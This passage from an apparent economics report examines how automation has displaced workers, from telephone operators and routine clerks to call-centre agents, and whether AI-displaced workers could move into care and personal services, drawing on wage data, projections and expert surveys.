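Restaurants and beauty parlours gained 0.93 points, about three fifths of what telephone exchanges lost. If the women had spread out in proportion to existing jobs, restaurants would have gained only about 0.06 points. This supports the claim that personal services absorb displaced labour, though some of the smaller estimates in the table could be due to chance.

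The move lowered the pay of those who made it. Young women's average pay, judged by the typical income in each occupation, fell by about 1%. If the whole fall came from the 1.5% of jobs that had changed, the new jobs paid roughly half as much as operating a switchboard. This estimate is rough. The older women in the group, who more often became secretaries, lost little or nothing.

Pay within each occupation did not noticeably fall, but wage data for the period are so limited that Feigenbaum and Gross cannot rule out a change of 10% in either direction. Pay should have fallen if too many women had crowded into the same work.

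The new jobs arose because employers found new uses for the women. Most of the growth in secretarial work came from local industries that had not employed secretaries before. Dial telephones did not create these jobs by making the economy more productive, since they saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone each year and telephone charges usually went up. In cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, however, young women's employment fell after the switch to dial, so displaced workers depend on other employers having enough customers to hire them.

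### The decline of routine work after 1980

Computers later removed many more jobs. David Autor and David Dorn (2013) found in *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs* that routine office and factory work, much of it in the middle of the pay range, became a smaller part of the economy between 1980 and 2005. Well-paid professional work and low-paid service work both grew, which economists call job polarisation.

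Autor and Dorn's service occupations include waiters, cleaners, security guards, childcare workers, hairdressers and home health aides. These jobs' share of all hours worked rose from about 10% to 13%, and from about 13% to 20% among people with no education beyond high school. Pay in these jobs also grew faster than in most other work open to people with little education.

The explanation resembles the example of shirts and piano lessons. Computers make routine production cheaper, but they can't clean a hotel room or cut hair, so spending and workers move to services. In Autor and Dorn's model, service pay rises relative to pay for routine work if firms can replace routine workers with computers more easily than customers can replace services with goods.

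Autor and Dorn compared 722 local labour markets across the United States. Some had specialised in routine work for decades because of the industries that settled there. These areas later adopted more computers, and their less educated workers moved into service jobs faster than those elsewhere. Earnings there grew at the top and bottom of the pay range relative to the middle. Offshoring, an ageing population and richer customers explained the pattern less well than specialisation in routine work did.

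This is the closest precedent for the idea that human labour will end up in personal services, and it supports the prediction about jobs better than the one about pay. Service jobs were badly paid, so a clerk who became a waiter usually took a pay cut. But the extra workers did not push service wages down, because demand also grew.

Some of that demand came from people whom computers had made richer. The areas that lost routine work also attracted graduates, who could pay for restaurants and childcare. AI is now taking over tasks that graduates do. If their incomes fall, service workers could face more competition for jobs and have fewer customers.

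The service occupations also overlap only partly with Imas's relational sector. They include cleaners and security guards, although few customers care whether a human does that work. Nurses, teachers and therapists fall outside them because they count as professionals, whose jobs were growing at the better-paid end of the labour market. Job polarisation therefore doesn't show that work must be badly paid if customers want a person to do it.

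Local comparisons also don't show what happened to individuals, since a town can gain waiters and lose clerks without any clerk becoming a waiter. In *Disappearing Routine Jobs* (2017), Guido Matias Cortes, Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu found that a few demographic groups accounted for most of the decline in routine work. The same groups accounted for much of the growth in low-paid manual and service work, but also for much of the growth in the number of people without jobs, so personal services made up for only part of the lost routine work.

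### What people lose when they lose a job

Displaced workers often earn less for many years. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan followed people in Pennsylvania who had spent at least six years with an employer before a mass layoff. Six years after losing their jobs, these workers still earned about 25% less than if they had kept them.

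Workers who lose their jobs lose much more in earnings when unemployment is high. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, studied American men who had spent at least three years with a larger employer. Over 20 years, those who lost their jobs in a mass layoff lost the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings if unemployment was below 6% at the time, and 2.8 years' earnings if it was above 8%. For a man earning $50,000 a year, those losses would be $70,000 and $140,000.

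Most of these layoffs had causes other than automation, but new technology seems to make the losses worse. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (2023), J. Carter Braxton and Bledi Taska measured how much employers had raised their requirements for computer and software skills in each occupation. People who lost jobs in occupations where these requirements had risen most lost more earnings, because they tended to move to lower-paid work that still used their old skills. Braxton and Taska attribute 45% of the average earnings loss after displacement to technological change.

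These studies are a poor guide to what happens if firms automate by hiring fewer beginners, as many seem to have done since 2022. A 23-year-old who never becomes an accountant has no established salary to lose. But a sudden wave of layoffs among experienced office workers would probably cause similar losses, even if the economy soon created enough new jobs.

### Call centres

Call-centre agents are today's closest equivalent to telephone operators. According to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, their number worldwide in 2026 was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment fell year on year in each of the latest eight quarters, but in none of the 62 earlier quarters since 2009 for which Revelio has figures. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots.

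Other office work in middle-income countries has continued to grow, but few former agents move into the better-paid jobs. Of those who change occupation, 10.8% move into technical support, software and similar jobs, where median pay is 7–13% higher. Half go to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money, so the most common move so far is to similar work rather than to care or hospitality. However, Revelio relies heavily on online professional profiles, which waiters and carers are less likely to have, so it may miss some moves into personal services.

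The Philippines, one of the main countries for outsourced call centres, seems to contradict this picture. Its contact centres and related office services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, a rise of 3.7% to 1.68 million, according to national industry association figures reported in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026).

Both sets of figures can be correct. Suppose a company replaces 100 call-centre agents in America with AI and 60 agents in Manila. The Philippines gains 60 jobs, but the worldwide total falls by 40. AI may encourage such moves. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that countries can trade labour more easily when language is less of a barrier. The Philippine figures also include office work other than answering calls, and they end before the latest and steepest part of the decline that Revelio reports.

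Growth in business can also hide automation's effect on jobs. In a 2025 study cited by The Straits Times, AI assistance helped customer support agents resolve 15% more problems an hour. If all Philippine agents had improved that much in a year, the industry would have needed 19% more business to increase its staff by 3.7%. With no extra business, it would have needed 13% fewer agents.

The industry had aimed for 2.5 million workers by 2028, but its best case is now 2.14 million. Reaching that would still require growth of about 4% a year, so the cut may only correct an unrealistic target. Proposed American restrictions on foreign call centres could also reduce hiring, regardless of AI.

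### Jobs that did not exist in 1940

The secretaries who appeared in new industries after 1920 were part of a much larger growth in new kinds of work. In *New Frontiers*, David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller (2024) traced this growth through the job titles that the US Census Bureau added to its lists each decade. They estimated that about 60% of employment in 2018 was in specialities that did not exist in 1940.

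Several of the new titles are in personal services. Mental health counsellors joined the list in 1970, sommeliers in 2010 and drama therapists in 2018. Richer customers therefore create new work for people, as Imas expects. But a new title can also be a specialised version of an old job. Feigenbaum and Gross give the example of a medical stenographer, who does the usual work of a stenographer for a doctor. The 60% figure therefore overstates how much work has changed since 1940.

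Between 1940 and 1980, much new work was in middle-paid factory and clerical occupations. Since 1980, most new work has been in highly paid professions, with a smaller share in low-paid services. Someone who lost a routine job after 1980 was therefore less likely to find new work at similar pay without going back to college.

The study also used patents to distinguish inventions that automate an occupation's tasks from those that improve what the occupation produces. The second kind increased demand for workers and led to new specialities, while automation reduced demand. The harm from automation has grown over the past four decades, but the benefit from the other inventions has not. Even before generative AI, the creation of new work was having more trouble keeping up with automation.

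### Why AI might be different

Past automation rarely eliminated whole occupations. The economist James Bessen found that of about 270 occupations in the 1950 American census, only one, lift operator, had disappeared by 2010 mainly because of automation. In most of the others, machines took over some tasks and people kept the rest. The switch to dial telephones was very fast within each city but took nearly 60 years to reach the whole country.

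People have repeatedly underestimated how many new uses employers would find for labour. Someone in 1920 who knew that most young telephone operators would lose their jobs could not have listed the local firms that would later hire their first secretary, and might reasonably have predicted mass unemployment among young women in those cities. So our inability to name the jobs AI might create is weak evidence that there won't be any.

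However, automating telephone exchanges affected a much smaller share of jobs than AI might. The exchanges provided about 3% of young women's jobs in the cities that Feigenbaum and Gross studied, and automation removed about half of these. In 2022, 57% of the young workers in ADP's payroll records were in the occupations most exposed to AI. If AI removed even a fifth of those jobs, the loss would be more than seven times as large as a share of the group's jobs.

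Automatic telephone exchanges couldn't do office work or serve restaurant customers, so both of the operators' main alternatives were safe from them. AI that replaces a call-centre agent can do much of a secretary's work as well. If offices had been closed to the young women of the 1920s and 1930s, restaurants and beauty parlours would have had to take in about 60% more of them than they did, which would have put more downward pressure on pay. Because AI also threatens office jobs, it is more likely than earlier automation to shift workers into hands-on personal services, at least until robots improve, and that shift is more likely to lower wages.

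#### The comparison with horses

The economist Wassily Leontief argued in 1983 that human labour might lose its importance as horses had. Railways replaced horses on long journeys in the 19th century, but the number of horses in the United States still grew quickly because goods and passengers needed transport to and from the stations. Lorries and tractors later took over these short journeys and the farm work. The country had about 26 million horses and mules just before 1920 and about 3 million in 1960.

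Gregory Clark adds in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007) that there was always a wage at which the horses could have kept working, but it was too low to pay for their feed. Barnett fears the same could happen to people. Machines have long increased demand for labour, but the comparison shows that this can end when they become able to do the tasks once left to workers.

Horses could do little except pull and carry, so they had no other work to move to when engines did this better. People can learn new work, which has been their main protection in the past, but this protects them less against machines that can also learn. People can also own property and vote, which can give them an income without a job but doesn't make their labour more valuable.

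A more important difference for employment is that people sometimes want a person, rather than a machine, to provide a service. Even horses have benefited from a similar preference, since a motorcycle is no substitute for someone who wants to ride a horse. The American Horse Council counted about 6.7 million horses in 2023, more than twice as many as in 1960, and most are used for riding, racing and showing. Still, that is only a quarter of the peak number, and the country's population has tripled since then.

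## Personal and care work today: numbers, pay, funding and machines

Tens of millions of people already do the kinds of work that may remain for humans. The largest occupation in the United States is home health and personal care aide, someone who helps old, disabled or chronically ill people with washing, dressing, meals and housework. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) counted 4.3 million aides in May 2025. There were about 4.0 million a year earlier, according to Home Health Line's *Home health aides among largest occupations in the U.S* (2025).

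The table compares pay with the national median of $24.51 an hour.

| Occupation | Employees | Median hourly pay | Share of national median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiters | 2.27m | $16.94 | 69% |
| Home health and personal care aides | 4.31m | $17.21 | 70% |
| Preschool teachers | 0.48m | $18.34 | 75% |
| Nursing assistants | 1.45m | $20.32 | 83% |
| Mental health and addiction counsellors | 0.49m | $28.53 | 116% |
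| Marriage and family therapists | 0.07m | $32.18 | 131% |
| Registered nurses | 3.38m | $46.90 | 191% |

Childcare workers earn a median of $16.82 an hour, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages*, and the group of personal care jobs that includes hairdressers earns $17.51. Elementary school teachers earn an average of $72,650 a year, 4% more than the average employee. The claim that personal services pay too little for a middle-class life is therefore true of home care, childcare and waiting tables, but not of nursing, therapy or school teaching.

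### Official projections

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) projects that the United States will add 5.9 million jobs between 2025 and 2035, an increase of 3.5%. Private health care and social assistance would add 2.2 million jobs, while office and administrative work would lose 752,100. Most of the growth in care is in badly paid jobs. Aides would gain 847,300 jobs, according to Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026), more than four times the 194,700 that WageDex's *Registered Nurse Job Outlook* gives for registered nurses.

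The shift towards personal services would still be slow. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Utilities fastest job growth, private healthcare and social assistance most new jobs* (2026) gives these figures:

| Sector | Growth, 2025–35 | New jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Private health care and social assistance | 9.5% | 2,204,800 |
| Arts, entertainment and recreation | 5.7% | 153,100 |
| Hotels and restaurants | 4.3% | 607,400 |
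| Other services, including hairdressing | 3.8% | 246,800 |
| Private education | 2.5% | 102,100 |

The percentages imply that these sectors now employ about 51 million people. Their share of all jobs would rise from roughly 30% to 31% over ten years.

The Bureau expects care work to grow mainly because the population is ageing and more people have chronic illnesses, not because richer customers want more human contact. It assumes full employment and technological progress at its historical pace, and warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster. The projections therefore can't show whether AI will displace workers or where those workers would go.

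Childcare shows that a service can shrink even though parents want a person to provide it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Childcare Workers* projected in the previous round, for 2024–34, that employment would fall by 3% because families are having fewer children and care is becoming more expensive. Baumol's cost disease raises spending on a service only if customers keep buying it at the higher price.

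Across 31 OECD countries, there are about five long-term care workers for every 100 people over 65 on average, according to *Dolls, humanoids and artificial caregivers* (O'Sullivan, 2026). The ratio has hardly changed in a decade, so the workforce has grown only about as fast as the older population. England had 1.6 million filled jobs in adult social care in 2024/25 and may need 470,000 more by 2040, according to the workforce body Skills for Care. Japan's health ministry estimates that the country will need 2.72 million care workers by 2040, but the number fell slightly in the 2023 financial year, to 2.13 million, even as the population aged. An older population needs more care, but the workforce grows only if enough people are willing to do the work at the pay offered.

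### How large is the relational sector?

Imas says that nearly 50 million people in the United States work in the more relational sectors, but gives no breakdown. The figure is plausible as a count of everyone in those fields, since whole occupational groups in the May 2025 survey add up to 48.5 million, or 31% of employees. But these groups include dishwashers, pharmacy technicians and graphic designers, so the last column of the table counts only occupations that consist largely of dealing with the people served.

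| Field | Whole group | Mostly personal work | Who remains in the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 17.7m | 12.0m | nurses, doctors, dentists, therapists, aides |
| Education | 9.1m | 8.5m | teachers and teaching assistants |
| Social services | 2.7m | 2.7m | everyone |
| Food service | 13.7m | 3.0m | waiters and bartenders |
| Arts, media and sport | 2.0m | 0.6m | performers, athletes, coaches, directors |
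| Personal care | 3.3m | 3.3m | everyone |
| Total | 48.5m | about 30m | |

The total drops by more than a third, mostly because it no longer includes cooks and fast-food workers. About 14 million of the remaining 30 million are in occupations that typically pay more than the national median, such as nursing, school teaching and social work.

These 30 million people also do some tasks that don't need a human. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Home Health and Personal Care Aides* lists six typical duties: helping with bathing and dressing, doing housework, organising appointments, arranging transport, shopping and cooking, and keeping clients in touch with people. A client might insist on a person only for bathing and company, a third of the list. CareerFitter's *home health aides and personal care aides* lists 15 tasks and classes five as paperwork, administration or physical work suited to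 robots, which leaves two thirds for people. If between one third and two thirds of the work of all 30 million needed a person, that would amount to 10–20 million jobs, or 6–13% of employment. This is a rough estimate, because tasks take different amounts of time and aides may not be typical of the whole group.

The number of jobs could be higher, because some tasks are hard to separate. If a person with dementia can't be left alone for an afternoon, a machine that does the laundry doesn't reduce the hours a carer has to be there. But if a carer visits for half an hour and spends 15 minutes washing up, a dishwashing robot could halve the visit. The survey also leaves out self-employed people and those who work for private households, who together hold 39% of childcare jobs.

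### Why care pays little

Almost anybody can become an aide, because employers typically ask only for a high school diploma, or sometimes no qualification, and provide short training. A nurse must graduate from an approved programme, pass an exam and obtain a state licence, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Registered Nurses*. Nurses earn 2.7 times as much as aides, partly because these requirements limit who can become a nurse and partly because the training enables nurses to do more.

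Unpaid care by relatives limits what private customers will pay. Suppose an agency charges $30 an hour for an aide, to cover wages, travel, insurance and administration. A woman on the median wage who pays a fifth of it in tax takes home $19.61 an hour, so she loses about $10 for every hour she works while an aide looks after her father. Unless the state pays or she has a career to protect, she will probably care for him herself. If AI reduced office pay, fewer families would find it worthwhile to hire an aide.

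Carers also have little bargaining power. Many work alone in clients' homes, which makes it hard to organise, and a strike could leave a client in bed all day. About 87% of direct care workers are women, according to Pension Policy International's *Underpaid and under pressure*, and employers have long been able to rely on women with few other options. Where a public programme sets the price of an hour's care, an agency can't raise its prices to cover higher wages.

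Care wages can rise, though. Aides earned a median of $25,280 a year in May 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and about $35,800 in May 2025. Their pay rose by 42%, while consumer prices rose by about 26%. The median for all jobs rose by 28%, so aides' pay went from 64% to 70% of that median. Labour shortages after the pandemic probably helped, because shops and warehouses competed for the same workers.

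Governments could raise care workers' pay further by raising the minimum wage, or by paying agencies more and requiring them to pass the money on. The economist Krista Ruffini found that after minimum wage increases, American nursing home staff stayed longer in their jobs and the quality of care improved. Stricter training requirements might also raise wages, but they would exclude some of the displaced workers who are expected to find jobs in care.

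### Would displaced workers push pay down?

The answer depends on how fast demand for care grows while they arrive. Suppose carers earn $17 an hour. A 10% higher wage would attract 15% more carers, but customers would buy 5% less care. If the number of people willing to work at any given wage rises by s per cent, and the amount of care that customers want at any given wage rises by d per cent, then approximately

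percentage change in the wage = (d − s) ÷ (1.5 + 0.5)

| Extra workers (s) | Extra demand (d) | Hourly wage | Carers in work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | none | $15.30 | +5% |
| 20% | 10% | $16.15 | +12.5% |
| 20% | 20% | $17.00 | +20% |
| none | 20% | $18.70 | +15% |

If a minimum wage of $17 stopped pay from falling in the top row, some people who wanted care jobs would not find one.

24 Hour Caregivers' *America Will Need Nearly 850,000 More Home Care Workers by 2035* (2026), a care company's press release, repeats the Bureau's projection that employment of aides will grow by 18.1%. If demand grew by that much, and a third of the 752,100 office jobs projected to be lost each sent a new worker into home care, supply would grow by about 6% and pay would rise by 6%. If AI instead removed a fifth of all office and administrative jobs, or about 3.8 million, the same third would increase supply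 by 29% and pay would fall by 5–6%. The responses to wages used here are invented, so only the direction of the result matters. Growing demand could absorb a moderate inflow, as it did for service workers after 1980, but probably not a very large one.

Large job losses could also reduce demand for paid care. A laid-off accountant may look after his mother himself instead of hiring an aide. He may also apply for a care job.

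### Who pays for care

Governments buy much of this work. Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, covered about three fifths of the country's spending on long-term care in 2022, according to the health research organisation KFF. The public sector also employs about 86% of elementary school teachers, compared with 16% of registered nurses, though many nurses work in private hospitals that depend on public insurance.

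When the public budget for care is fixed, raising carers' pay means funding fewer hours of care. At $30 an hour, $30 million pays for a million hours. If higher wages raise the price to $33, the same budget pays for about 909,000. However much people value care, carers as a group can't earn more from that budget unless the government increases it.

At today's average pay of $36,120, the 847,300 additional aides would earn about $31 billion a year. A law passed in July 2025 cuts federal Medicaid spending by about $900 billion over ten years, according to the Congressional Budget Office. The cuts apply to all of Medicaid, not just long-term care, but federal rules let states decide whether to offer most kinds of home care, which makes it an obvious place for states to save money. Some of the projected jobs may therefore never be created, even if people need the care.

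Automation could reduce the money available for care in countries that fund it from wages. The standard contribution to Germany's long-term care insurance was 3.6% of pay in 2025, though childless people paid more and parents with several young children paid less. If labour's share of national income fell from 60% to 45%, the same contribution rate would raise a quarter less relative to national income. The government could make up the shortfall by taxing profits, and an economy made richer by AI could afford to pay carers much more. But doing so would be a political decision, whereas Imas's argument depends mainly on what households choose to buy.

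### Machines in care

Japan has subsidised robots in nursing homes for years. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka, 2021) used differences in local subsidies to separate the effect of robots from other differences between homes. Homes that adopted robots employed more carers and nurses on flexible contracts and found it easier to keep staff. Regular nurses' monthly pay fell, which may reflect a lighter workload. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2025), by the same researchers, followed homes over time and again found more staff and better retention in homes with robots, particularly monitoring robots.

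A sensor that detects when a resident gets out of bed saves a carer some night-time rounds, but it can't wash or lift anyone. These results are good evidence that simple machines can make care jobs more bearable, but only weak evidence about robots that could do most of a carer's work. Some machines have not saved time. The anthropologist James Wright, in *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), describes staff at a nursing home who gave up on a lifting robot within days because wheeling it between rooms took too long.

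Many of the care robots that drew attention in 2026 provide company instead. *How large is China's companion robot market?* (Li, Chen and Yu, 2026) describes robots in a Shenzhen nursing home that recite poetry, lead tai chi and play Chinese chess. O'Sullivan reports that a doll in Seoul asks a nursing home resident how she feels and encourages her to eat and take her medicine. The Japanese care-home operator Charm Care has been trying out humanoid robots since July and is investing ¥300 million in their maker, according to the press release *Japan's donut robotics and Charm Care Build New Eldercare Business Model* (APOC Wire, 2026), which presents the robots as assistants to staff. *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (ABC News, 2026) describes one robot already working in a private home, but calls robots that are both helpful and lifelike "still mostly a pipe dream".

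The Chinese technology commentator 脑极体 (2026), in *护工不是人*, divides care into physical work, emotional work and cognitive work, such as remembering medicines and noticing when something is wrong. Machines have made more progress with conversation and reminders than with washing and lifting. If customers' wish for human company were the main thing protecting these jobs, one would expect nearly the opposite. Carers are still safe from automation mostly because their work is physically difficult. However, some residents may have accepted a robot's company because no human company was available, so their acceptance doesn't show that they prefer it.

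Household robots might also change who does the work without fully automating it. The company 1X put a humanoid on sale in October 2025 for $20,000, or $499 a month, and planned to have remote operators steer it through chores it had not learned. The monthly fee is about what an aide earns in 29 hours. If the robots became good at housework, operators in poorer countries could use them to do some chores that now require someone in the client's home.

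### Who could move into care

Displaced office clerks are more likely to move into care than displaced lorry drivers, judging by who does these jobs now. Most American clerks are women, as are most carers. Few men have chosen care work, and the pay gives those who lose driving or factory jobs little reason to take it up.

How much income people lose by becoming aides depends on their old job. A customer service representative would go from an average of $46,590 a year to $36,120, a cut of 22%. A paralegal, whose average pay is $69,700, would lose 48%. People with savings or a working partner may keep looking for office work instead, so they might enter care work only after a long time without a job.

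The customer service representative would earn more as a nurse, an average of $101,420, but a nursing degree typically takes four years. Going without the old salary for that long would cost about $186,000, which the higher pay would make up in about three and a half years, ignoring tuition and tax. Somebody who starts at 30 has decades to benefit, while somebody who starts at 55 would qualify at 59, break even at about 62, and might struggle with the lifting and night shifts. Retraining therefore suits younger workers, and older ones are more likely to end up in jobs with short training and low pay.

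Location is less of a barrier, because old people live everywhere. But nurses' pay ranges from about $77,000 in Alabama and South Dakota to $150,280 in California, and a nursing or teaching licence from one state is not always valid in another.

PHI's *Direct Care Workers in the United States* (2025) estimates that direct care will have 9.7 million job openings over a decade, including those created by workers who leave. For aides, the press release from 24 Hour Caregivers gives 760,500 openings a year. About 85,000 of these come from growth, and the rest, almost 90%, replace aides who move to another occupation or stop working.

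## Surveys and forecasts of job loss

Official job projections assume that technology advances at its historical pace. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of what people expect if AI advances much faster. The respondents were 69 economists, 52 "AI experts" (people who work for AI companies or on AI policy), 38 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the American public. They took eight hours on average to complete the survey, which ran from October 2025 to February 2026.

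Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey. The economists who took part were younger and less often cited than those invited overall, and only two came from the list of especially well-known economists. The paper gives extra weight to underrepresented regions and levels of experience, but this can't correct for a stronger interest in AI among participants.

### Three scenarios for 2030

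Respondents considered three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030. A task counted only if AI could do it as cheaply and reliably as a human professional.

- **Slow:** AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs of up to five days, and robots do the dishes as fast as people in any American home.
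- **Rapid:** No freelance programmer, paralegal or customer service agent can outperform AI, years of research take days or months, and robots can clean up and fix the plumbing in any home in the world.

On average, economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. The other groups' averages for the rapid scenario were between 13% and 18%. A separate expert panel answered the same question in February 2026. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% probability, compared with a median of 10% among economists in the main survey.

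AI in late 2026 doesn't fit any one scenario. Some of the research done by AI is already close to the rapid scenario. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI published a solution in September to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow, which about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours. But in the tests described earlier, AI agents failed at most whole freelance projects and a simulated robot could hardly load a dishwasher, which is worse than in the slow scenario.

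Office work may continue to change faster than physical work. Mertens and colleagues found that AI's success rate on text-based tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to over 70% in late 2025. If the trend continues, AI will do most text-based tasks to a minimally sufficient standard 88–97% of the time by 2030. If physical work changes more slowly, this would push people towards hands-on services more strongly than the rapid scenario, in which robots can also do much of that work.

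### What economists expect by 2050

The table gives median forecasts for the United States. Participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one.

| | Latest figure in the survey | Economists, overall forecast | Economists, rapid scenario | AI experts, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | 62.6% | 58.3% | 55% | 54% |
| Unemployment | 4% | 5% | 6% | 8% |
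| Labour share | 55.5% | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $93,175 | $100,000 | $95,000 |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71% | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Annual growth in GDP | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 5.3% |

Economists therefore expect rapid progress to reduce work and labour's share of income but still make the typical household richer. Most of the gain, however, would go to others. With rapid progress, the economy would be 25% larger in 2050 than in their overall forecast, but median household income would be only 7% higher.

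Unemployment rises little because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. Karger and colleagues estimate AI's effect on labour force participation by comparing the rapid scenario with the slow one, in which economists expect participation of 59.2% in 2050. The difference of 4.2 percentage points is about 11 million people, which they round to 10 million lost jobs. Some of these people might choose to stop working because they had become richer. The Congressional Budget Office, however, projects participation of about 62% in 2050, and if that is the right baseline, rapid progress would remove about 19 million people from the labour force.

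The economists are very unsure about the 55%. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, gives the typical economist's 80% interval as 45.5% to 61%. Combining all the economists' forecasts, which also accounts for the disagreement between them, gives about a one in seven chance that participation would be below 45% in the rapid scenario.

#### Where the jobs would be

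In the rapid scenario, economists expect care and service work to grow from 46% of the labour force in 2025 to 57% in 2050. This category is much broader than personal and care services, and its share rises largely because the labour force shrinks. Service workers would increase only from about 29% to 31% of all adults, the same share as in the economists' overall forecast. Compared with that forecast, rapid progress would remove other jobs equal to about 4% of the adult population but add service jobs equal to less than 1%. Most displaced workers would leave the labour force instead of moving into services.

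AI experts are even less optimistic about services. Their forecasts for the rapid scenario imply that service workers would fall to 27% of adults.

The economists also ranked occupations by expected job growth between 2025 and 2030. Personal service workers, personal care workers, health professionals and the armed forces were near the top, and clerks, machine operators and assemblers were at the bottom. The ranking hardly changed when economists assumed rapid progress, and it was unrelated to Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores. Each economist saw only ten of the 43 occupational groups, so about 16 people judged each group.

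### Why the forecasts differ

People may disagree about AI and jobs because they disagree about how good AI will become, or about what good AI would do to the economy. Suppose Anna gives rapid progress a 10% chance and Ben gives it 30%, but both think it would lower labour force participation by four percentage points. Their overall forecasts then differ by only 0.8 points. If they instead agree about AI progress, but Anna expects participation of 60% and Ben expects 50%, their forecasts differ by ten points.

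Karger and colleagues found that economists disagree mostly about the economic outcome of a given scenario, and very little about how likely each scenario is. Disagreement about outcomes within a scenario accounted for 40% of the variance (a measure of spread) in their forecasts of labour force participation in 2050, and disagreement about the scenarios' likelihood for only 0.2%. The other 60% came from each economist's own uncertainty.

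The 40% probably overstates how much economists disagree about AI's effects. About four fifths of it comes from the slow and moderate scenarios, where they may also disagree about retirement or immigration. The scenarios also describe AI only up to 2030, so any disagreement about its progress over the following 20 years counts as disagreement about economics. The forecasts for 2030 don't have this second problem, and economists still disagree far more about outcomes (12%) than about AI (0.2%). Better tests of AI are therefore unlikely to settle the argument about jobs.

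The economists expected modest effects mainly because new technology spreads slowly. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. The survey website displayed historical data prominently, which may have encouraged respondents to stay close to past trends.

### Which policies they support

Respondents also judged six policies and predicted how each would change participation by 2030. The last column gives the economists' median predictions, with a range where their overall forecast and the rapid scenario differed.

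| Policy | Economists in favour | Public in favour | Change in participation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for displaced workers | 71.8% | 78.5% | +0.5 to +1 |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 62.3% | 64.0% | 0 |
| Federal programme to speed up AI | 55.8% | 44.6% | 0 |
| UBI of $1,000 a month | 37.4% | 47.9% | −2 |
| Tax on AI's electricity use | 30.5% | 55.2% | 0 |
| Guaranteed job at $15 an hour or more | 13.7% | 57.1% | +1 to +2 |

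The predicted fall in participation under UBI is equivalent to about five million people. Economists disliked the 15% sales tax that would fund the payment, and they thought the payment would let some people stop working, especially older workers and second earners. These people would be choosing to leave their jobs because they had a new income, which is very different from losing a job to a machine.

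The question about whether the government should adopt each policy did not specify how fast AI would progress, so the low support for UBI is also not a judgement about a world with little work left. Some respondents wrote that UBI would become inevitable in the rapid scenario, and some economists doubted that people could retrain as fast as AI took over their work.

### When AI researchers expect full automation

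Katja Grace and colleagues have surveyed AI researchers several times. In 2016, the median date by which researchers gave AI an even chance of outperforming people at every task was 2061, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). In the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, the median date was 2047. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that this date was 13 years earlier than in the previous survey, and that the date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116.

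The 69-year gap between the forecasts for all tasks (2047) and all occupations (2116) is hard to explain, because occupations consist of tasks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the gap to the time employers need to adopt the technology. But Grace and colleagues asked what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt, so the answers probably depend heavily on the wording. They also told researchers to ignore any advantage of being human, such as being acceptable as a juror, so even a correct date would not show when customers would stop wanting human workers.

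*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a newer survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, defines AGI as AI that beats 90% of professionals at nearly all their non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100 and, if so, expected it in 2050. Together, these answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) reported even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2040–2050, so the typical expert date has moved little despite a decade of rapid progress.

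Some people in the AI industry expect much faster change. Dario Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. With today's labour force, that would mean roughly 10 to 27 million more unemployed Americans than in July 2026, when the rate was 4.1%. Economists expect 6% in 2030 even if AI progresses rapidly. It is too early to say that Amodei was wrong, because his five years end in 2030.

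In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil, a co-founder of a company that aims to automate work, gave a median date of 2040 for full automation. That is 76 years earlier than the 2116 date from Grace and colleagues' survey.

### What workers and employers report

Workers report few job losses to AI so far. *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (Dixon, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 employed Americans in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, 6% had found a job that didn't exist before AI, and 9% had gained a promotion or advancement that they linked to AI.

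Three per cent of employed Americans would be nearly five million people, but in the survey it was only about 38, so a few careless answers would change the result considerably. The survey also left out anyone who was still unemployed, and those people may have been hit hardest.

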